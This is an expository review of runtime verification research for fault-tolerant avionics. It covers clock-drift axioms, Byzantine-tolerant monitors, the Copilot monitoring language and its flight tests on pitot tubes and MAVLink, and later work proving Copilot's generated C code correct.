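In *Systematic Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Time-Triggered Algorithms*, Rushby (1999) set out assumptions about clocks, message delays and schedules, and proved that any time-triggered system satisfying them behaves as if its nodes worked in lockstep. Engineers would then only have to show that their own bus satisfies the assumptions.

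However, no system could have satisfied them, as Pike discovered while verifying SPIDER's protocols. He had added axioms of his own to Rushby's and looked for a mathematical model that satisfied them all, to check that he had not introduced a contradiction. He could not find one, and eventually realised that three of Rushby's four main assumptions were already inconsistent.

Pike (2005), in *A Note on Inconsistent Axioms in Rushby's Systematic Formal Verification*, explains the errors. One axiom limited how fast a clock can drift. If C(t) is the clock's reading at true time t, and ρ is the maximum drift rate, it required

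(1 − ρ)(t₁ − t₂) ≤ C(t₁) − C(t₂) ≤ (1 + ρ)(t₁ − t₂)

for any two times. But if t₁ is earlier than t₂, then t₁ − t₂ is negative and the lower limit is greater than the upper one. The axiom also failed for very short intervals, because a digital clock counts whole ticks and there may be no whole number between the limits. Another axiom required the reading to increase between any two moments, however close, which a clock that ticks cannot do. The axiom about message delays implied that a node had sent the same message at several different times.

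Rushby's proofs did not depend on these contradictions. But anything follows from contradictory axioms, so someone else could have used them to "prove" that a defective bus was correct. The journal's reviewers and the many researchers who had cited the paper, including Pike, had apparently not noticed the contradictions. Goodloe and Pike took the episode as a sign that these constraints are difficult to formulate. Since the constraints are also essential, monitoring them at runtime would be useful.

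### Why a monitor cannot check a clock against true time

Pike's corrected version of the drift limit applies when t₁ is no earlier than t₂ and rounds the limits outwards to whole ticks:

⌊(1 − ρ)(t₁ − t₂)⌋ ≤ C(t₁) − C(t₂) ≤ ⌈(1 + ρ)(t₁ − t₂)⌉

If ρ is 10⁻⁴, a good clock may gain or lose up to 100 microseconds in one second, so two good clocks that started together may end up about 200 microseconds apart. To keep them within 20 microseconds, the nodes would have to resynchronise at least every tenth of a second.

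Goodloe and Pike point out that a monitor cannot check this limit directly, because t₁ and t₂ are true times and the monitor has only its own clock. It can still compare a node's clock with its own. If the node's clock gains 250 microseconds per second on the monitor's, at least one of them must have exceeded its limit, but the monitor cannot determine which. If the gain is 150 microseconds per second, both clocks may be within their limits, with the node's running 75 microseconds fast and the monitor's 75 slow. But the node's clock could also be 200 microseconds fast and the monitor's 50 fast, in which case the monitor would miss a violation.

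More clocks help a monitor identify one that differs from the rest, but not detect a cause that speeds them all up together. A more accurate monitor clock helps more. If it drifts by no more than one microsecond per second, only measured drifts between about 99 and 101 microseconds per second remain doubtful. The survey's conclusion assumes that the monitor's clock is no better than the node's, so whether it holds depends partly on what hardware the designers can afford.

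The monitor can also look for the consequences of bad timing, such as missed deadlines. Random hardware failures can also cause these, and one observation usually isn't enough to tell which is the cause. Goodloe and Pike suggest using statistics. If deadlines are missed more often than the known hardware failure rate would explain, or by a large margin, a design error becomes more likely. This requires good data on how often hardware faults occur, which they note is scarce.

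Deadlines let a monitor check some properties that it otherwise could not. It can establish that a valve did not open within 50 milliseconds, for example, but never that the valve will not eventually open. Because clocks are imperfect, the monitor still cannot be sure about events close to the deadline. If a message arrives exactly on time, an observer whose clock is 100 microseconds fast will judge it late, and one whose clock is 100 microseconds slow will judge it early. Engineers can prevent false alarms by allowing an extra 100 microseconds, but then a message that is almost 200 microseconds late may go unreported.

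Ganguly and Bonakdarpour (2023), in *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification*, include this uncertainty in the monitor's result. They extend LOLA, the language for streams of values, to systems whose clocks differ by no more than a known amount. When two events are too close together to put in order, the monitor computes every value consistent with the clocks. If x could be 3 or 5 and y could be 1 or 3, their sum could be 4, 6 or 8. A requirement that the sum stay below 10 holds, while a requirement that it stay below 7 is undecided. Their method handles imperfect clocks but assumes that the monitors and the links between them are reliable.

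### Faulty monitors and missing evidence

Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, study monitors that may themselves be Byzantine. Each monitor observes only some of the system's events, and up to m monitors may report anything. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the good monitors can reconstruct everything that happened if and only if at least 2m + 1 monitors observed each event.

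The method takes a single exchange, in which every monitor sends its observations to all the others. A monitor accepts an event it did not observe itself if m + 1 monitors report it, because at least one of them must be good. If 2m + 1 monitors observed the event, m + 1 good reports remain even if the m faulty monitors don't report it. With only 2m observers, a real event may get just m good reports, and m faulty monitors can send the same number of reports of an event that never happened. An outsider also needs m + 1 matching verdicts before trusting the result, so that at least one comes from a good monitor.

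Violations are easier to detect than compliance is to confirm. A monitor can report that consensus has failed as soon as it has two conflicting values, but it needs every value to confirm consensus, because a missing value might differ.

These results partly correct the survey. Goodloe and Pike expected distributed monitors to need a full Byzantine agreement algorithm, which takes at least four participants to tolerate one fault. One exchange among three monitors is enough for a sound verdict, provided that all three observed every event. The survey's design with one monitor per node does not meet that condition, because only one monitor observes what each node received. If that monitor is faulty and reports a wrong value, an agreement algorithm can ensure that all the good monitors accept the same value, but not that the value is true. To tolerate one faulty monitor, the designers would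 have to let three monitors observe each node, which requires more wiring and message copying.

The proof assumes that every message between monitors eventually arrives. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) prove that if an adversary can delay or suppress these messages, no monitor checking a property that involves several nodes can guarantee a verdict that is correct, definite and delivered by a deadline.

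If a node reports an event that completes a violation but the report never arrives, the monitor has the same information as if the event had never happened. Any definite answer is wrong in one of these two cases, so a monitor that must be both correct and punctual needs a third possible answer, "unknown".

Kekatos and colleagues tested a protocol with this third answer on a swarm of four robots whose missions a language model had planned. The tests included nine incidents with a violation. Separate checks on each robot gave a false all-clear in all nine, an ordinary central monitor in three, and the new protocol in none. The protocol used numbered events, which reveal gaps, and a short regular message stating the latest number. Leaving out the regular message saved less than 7% of the traffic but led to 25 false all-clears in 72 checks. With full reporting, the protocol avoided false all-clears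 but returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks.

The theorem depends on messages having no maximum delay, so it does not apply directly to a time-triggered bus, where a message that fails to arrive in its slot is evidence of a fault. This supports Goodloe and Pike's interest in such buses. Even there, the monitor cannot tell from a missing copy which value the node received, so it may still be unable to determine whether the nodes agree. The result also complicates the survey's view that a monitor does no harm if it goes silent when it fails, because its silence looks the same as an all-clear unless it regularly signals that it is working.

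Neither theorem covers the survey's hardest case, in which monitors may be Byzantine, messages may be lost, and the monitors must reach a verdict by a deadline. Rodríguez and colleagues set no deadlines and assume reliable links, while Kekatos and colleagues assume that nodes never falsify the events they report.

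## What did the report lead to?

Goodloe and Pike suggested several research directions in their survey, though they did not end it with a research agenda. They offered the three architectures as ideas for future research. They proposed monitoring consensus, and suggested checking the traffic on fault-tolerant buses such as TTEthernet against the message pattern the protocol prescribes. They thought statistics might help distinguish random hardware failures from design errors. They set aside steering, the question of what to do once a monitor has found a fault.

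By the end of 2011, the project behind the survey had flown monitors that resembled the third architecture, with one monitor per node. It used them to reach consensus on the airspeed sensors of a small test aircraft, rather than on an avionics bus. The project's main product was the Copilot language, whose compiler translates monitors into C.

### How a Copilot monitor works

*Copilot* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2010) introduced the language of the same name. A Copilot monitor reads selected variables at fixed times and checks the values against a specification, without adding probes to the program it watches. The user writes the specification as equations between streams of values, as in LOLA.

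The generated C code runs in constant time and constant memory. The monitor executes the same number of statements at every step, whatever the data, which makes its worst-case running time easier to calculate. It also never requests more memory while running. The compiler also produces the monitor's schedule, so the monitor can run on a small processor without an operating system.

Pike and colleagues illustrate the language with a rule for an engine: if the temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds, the engine must shut off immediately. The monitor samples the temperature every 0.1 seconds, and reads the shut-off variable one clock tick later. In slightly simplified notation, the specification is:

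```
temps        = [0, 0, 0] ++ temperature
overTempRise = drop 2 temps > 2.3 + temps
check        = overTempRise implies shutoff
```

The first line puts three zeros in front of the measured temperatures, which gives the monitor a short history. In the second line, "drop 2" skips two values, so the monitor compares readings two samples, or 0.2 seconds, apart. If the readings are 90.0, 91.2 and 92.5 degrees, the rise is 2.5 degrees and overTempRise becomes true. The check then fails unless the engine has shut off.

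At startup, the monitor compares the first two real readings with the zeros, so an engine at 20 degrees appears to have warmed by 20 degrees in 0.2 seconds. Unless the engine is off, the monitor raises a false alarm.

The project's final report, *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2011), introduced two more mistakes. It reversed the alarm condition, so the monitor would call the alarm function whenever the engine obeyed the rule. It also changed the sampling interval to 0.2 seconds but still compared readings two samples apart, a gap of 0.4 seconds. The journal version, *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012), fixed all three problems. It replaced the zeros with 500 degrees, the engine's maximum temperature, so that the first readings could not look like a rise.

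Copilot's designers needed three attempts to get a three-line example right. The mistake with the interval also reflects a weakness they acknowledge in the final report. Copilot measures time in ticks, so the meaning of a specification changes with the tick length. They wanted users to be able to write properties in seconds instead.

### Why sampling needs a shared clock

A monitor that only samples a variable may misread its history. Pike and colleagues give the example of a variable that should repeat the sequence 0, 1, 1:

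| What the variable does | What the monitor reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 (skips the second 0) | False alarm |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 (wrong) | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 (reads the first 1 twice) | Missed fault |

Both problems arise because the monitor reads values at the wrong times. In a hard real-time system, engineers can avoid this by giving the monitor and the program the same clock and a fixed schedule. The monitor then reads each value exactly once, after the program has had time to update it.

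Pike and colleagues conclude that false alarms are impossible under these conditions. If the monitor reads an unacceptable sequence, then the program is faulty, the monitor is faulty or the two have lost synchronisation, and they consider all three faults worth reporting. That is reasonable for a maintenance log, but a pilot warned about a healthy engine because the monitor's clock has drifted would still call it a false alarm.

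Even with a shared clock, the monitor can miss faults, because the program may depart from its schedule and still happen to have the expected values whenever the monitor samples them. Sampling therefore suits properties of data that change at a predictable rate, such as temperatures and airspeeds, better than properties of every action a program takes.

### Reliability drops off the list

The 2010 paper also gives four constraints for monitors. It keeps functionality, schedulability and certifiability from the survey but replaces reliability with a limit on the monitor's size, weight and power consumption. Pike and Goodloe's earlier project poster, which already described Copilot, still listed reliability.

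The new constraint addresses a concern raised in the survey about added hardware, but dropping the old one matters more, because a monitor could meet all four constraints in the new set and still cause more failures than it prevents.

In the final report, Pike and colleagues describe monitors as "the last line of defense" and say that they cannot be allowed to fail. The team generated millions of random Copilot programs and tested the compiled C code against an interpreter, which runs the specification directly. They also had two separate code generators translate the same specification, and used the tool CBMC to prove that the two C programs agreed for a limited number of steps, ten by default. These checks are evidence that the compiler works, but they don't measure how often a monitored aircraft would fail compared with an unmonitored one.

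### Five pitot tubes and a faulty computer

Aircraft measure airspeed with pitot tubes, which compare the pressure of the oncoming air with the static pressure around the aircraft. Problems with these tubes had contributed to several accidents, including the loss of an Air France A330 in 2009. *Runtime Verification for Ultra-Critical Systems* (Pike, Niller and Wegmann, 2011) tested whether Copilot monitors could add fault tolerance to an airspeed system that lacked it.

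They mounted five pitot tubes on the wings of an Edge 540, a scaled-down aircraft provided by a NASA Langley group. Four small processors ran the monitors, the minimum for tolerating one Byzantine fault. All four read one shared pressure sensor, and each also read a sensor of its own. A dedicated serial link connected every pair of processors. Sixteen times a second, the system went through these steps:

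1. Each monitor sampled the shared sensor and its own sensor.
2. It sent both readings to the other three monitors, which passed them on to each other. Every monitor thus had three copies of each reading from another node, one direct and two relayed.
3. It took a majority vote among the three copies.
4. For the shared sensor, it now had four readings, its own and three from the votes. It discarded the highest and lowest and averaged the other two.
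5. It took the median of this average and the four readings from the individual sensors.

The team flew five test flights. In each, one monitor simulated a permanent Byzantine fault by sending different pseudo-random values to the others. The team also blocked one tube with a cap, then a second and a third with sticky tape. Tape is a realistic hazard, since tape left over the static ports of Aeroperú Flight 603 in 1996 led to the deaths of all 70 people on board. The researchers also mention two control flights with every tube clear.

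When up to two of the five tubes were blocked, the three good monitors computed nearly the same plausible value, even though some raw readings were far off. When three were blocked, the monitors still agreed, but on a wrong value.

The last result is expected from the final step, since a median of five can withstand two wrong values but not three. However, the faulty node also contributes a value to that median, so if two other tubes are blocked, three of the five values may be wrong. The success with two blocked tubes is therefore encouraging, but it does not guarantee that the scheme can survive every combination of a faulty node and two blocked tubes.

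The experiment used the survey's third architecture, in which each monitor runs on the same processor as its node. Goodloe and Pike had hoped to "clamp on" fault tolerance like this, and the flights showed that it was possible on real hardware. The monitors detected disagreement and also produced a common value that the rest of the system could use. However, one processor only logged the results to a memory card for later analysis, so the experiment did not test how an aircraft would behave if it relied on them.

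The timing was also easier than it would be in an airliner, because all four processors took their time from one master clock. The experiment therefore avoided the clock problems that make up much of the survey's analysis. The master clock was a single point of failure, and Pike and colleagues acknowledge that a fully fault-tolerant version would need an algorithm to synchronise separate clocks.

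Copilot saved programming effort. The monitor took about 200 lines of Copilot, from which the compiler generated nearly 4,000 lines of C. In a small benchmark of the voting algorithm, handwritten C was only about 9% faster. Fitting the monitor's schedule to that of the rest of the system was a bigger problem than speed.

### Ghost packets

The final report adds a second case study, on MAVLink, a protocol for messages between small drones and their ground stations. A MAVLink message, or packet, starts with a fixed byte and ends with a 16-bit checksum. The same byte can also occur in the middle of a packet, and if the radio link drops out and comes back, the receiver may mistake it for the start of a new packet. The checksum usually fails, but occasionally it matches, and the receiver accepts a "ghost packet" that nobody sent.

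Pike and colleagues wrote a Copilot monitor that looks for valid packets beginning inside other valid packets. They ran it on about 660 megabytes of messages recorded over several months of ground tests with a real autopilot, and it found 32 of these ghost packets. Chance would produce a similar number, about 40, if the bytes were random, because one byte in 256 would match the starting byte and one in 65,536 of those would be followed by a matching checksum.

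A receiver that had stayed synchronised would have ignored all 32, so the monitor found opportunities for error rather than actual errors. But an autopilot could act on a ghost command after losing its link. Pike and colleagues suggest that receivers could guard against this by comparing packets' sequence numbers with the time.

They also ran MAVLink monitors live on three flights of an Edge 540, using a separate computer that read the autopilot's messages. One monitor extracted the aircraft's position. On one flight, the plotted path had small steps because the GPS receiver had lost tracking and was updating less often. The researchers did not know what had disturbed the receiver. The position monitor needed about 300 lines of Copilot and 350 lines of handwritten C, and the compiler generated about 2,500 more.

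This experiment came closer than the project's others to the survey's proposal to monitor bus traffic. The monitor listened to messages without changing the software that sent them. But MAVLink ran over an ordinary radio link, without the fixed schedule of a time-triggered bus.

### The missing buses

In their 2008 plan, Pike and colleagues named SPIDER and TTEthernet as the case studies. The final report mentions neither bus and does not explain the change. So the team never demonstrated its monitors on the kind of system the survey analyses in most detail.

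The final report also lists two of the survey's other directions as unfinished. Pike and colleagues still suggest using statistics to distinguish random faults from design errors, and note that the right response depends on which it is. They call steering critical, for example when a monitor finds that a control system has left its permitted operating range, but say they have not addressed it. A Copilot monitor can call any C function when it detects a violation, but someone else has to decide what that function should do.

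In the journal version, Pike and colleagues report that they had ported Copilot to an operating system that complies with ARINC 653, an avionics standard, and were planning experiments. They also note that certification under the DO-178 standard would require tests showing that each condition in the monitor's decisions can affect the outcome by itself, which Copilot's tools could not yet measure. Kaveh Darafsheh wrote a master's thesis on a related subject at East Carolina University, *Runtime Monitoring on Hard Real-Time Operating Systems* (Darafsheh, 2015), and Goodloe served on the thesis committee.

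### Copilot at NASA

Work on Copilot continued after the contract ended. Perez, Dedden and Goodloe wrote in *Copilot 3* (2020) that the second version was clumsy to use because embedded programs often store related values together in arrays or structures, which Copilot could not read. To monitor a GPS position, for example, a user had to write C code that unpacked it into separate variables. The third version can read such data directly, which required a new code generator and a considerable rewrite.

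Copilot also lost a useful feature in the rewrite. Version 2 could call automatic provers to check properties of a specification, which might have caught mistakes like those in the engine example. The developers removed this feature from later versions because it relied on outside software that nobody maintained any more, and they lacked the resources to do the work themselves.

Perez and colleagues connected Copilot to NASA's Core Flight System, a framework for flight software in which applications exchange messages. A monitoring application subscribes to the messages it needs, copies the data into variables that Copilot can read, and runs the monitor. They used this setup with ICAROUS, NASA software that helps drones avoid other aircraft. One monitor checked whether a traffic conflict had been detected shortly before ICAROUS took action. When a monitor found a violation, the application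 logged it.

They also justify monitoring on grounds the survey did not mention, that autonomous systems increasingly use machine learning and similar methods that are not suited to formal verification. Copilot was still a research project in 2020, with no plans to seek qualification from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

### Proving that the C code matches the monitor

In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2025), Scott, Perez and colleagues address the risk that Copilot's compiler produces faulty C code. Each time the compiler translates a monitor, their tool, CopilotVerifier, tries to prove the resulting C code correct. They did not try to prove the whole compiler correct, which has taken other teams years.

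Their running example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. Copilot represents the temperatures as an infinite stream, while the C code stores them in a five-element array, where each new value overwrites the oldest. The proof uses a technique called bisimulation. It must show that the two versions start with matching values and that, if they match before a step, they call the same functions with the same arguments during the step and still match afterwards. They therefore behave identically for any sequence of inputs, however long.

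CopilotVerifier can also prove either that neither version ever crashes or that both crash on exactly the same inputs. This matters because some operations that look harmless have no defined result in C, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store.

While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe uses of memory. Another bug was in the C code for a function that returns the sign of a number, which gave 1 for zero instead of 0. The Copilot developers have fixed the bugs. The project took just under a year, which the researchers consider modest for this much extra assurance.

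CopilotVerifier has another compiler translate the C code into a lower-level form called LLVM bitcode, then analyses the bitcode with a program named Crucible. Its proof therefore relies on Crucible's model of the bitcode and on the automatic solvers that check the formulas. The proof does not cover the later translation into machine code for a particular processor. It also takes the monitor's inputs as given, so it cannot show that the monitor sampled the right variable at the right time.

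It also does not show that the user specified the right property, which Scott and colleagues treat as a separate problem. For example, a tool of this kind could prove that C code matched the reversed engine alarm specification from 2011, even though the code would raise the alarm whenever the engine was behaving correctly.

### Influence and citation

The best evidence that the survey influenced later work is the project history in *Copilot 3*. According to Perez and colleagues, the survey was the team's first deliverable under the contract. It found most existing monitoring frameworks unsuitable for avionics. "Consequently", they write, the team began to develop a new framework.

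The 2008 plan had already scheduled a framework for generating monitors, so the survey more likely influenced the framework's design than the decision to build one. The survey's objections to changing certified code led naturally to sampling, and LOLA was one of the two main models for Copilot's language.

Citations are a poor measure of this influence. Perez and colleagues also cite the survey in their introduction, alongside two other works, but only as a reference on runtime verification. The 2011 conference paper and the final report draw on it much more but do not list it in their references. Both reuse its three incidents, partly word for word and with the same incorrect model number for the Boeing 777, and both adapt its requirements.

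Goodloe or Pike took part in all of this work, as an author or, for Darafsheh's thesis, as a committee member. The work shows that the survey guided Goodloe, Pike and their colleagues for years, but it is not evidence that aircraft manufacturers or regulators adopted its ideas. Scott and colleagues report that NASA uses Copilot for experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers.
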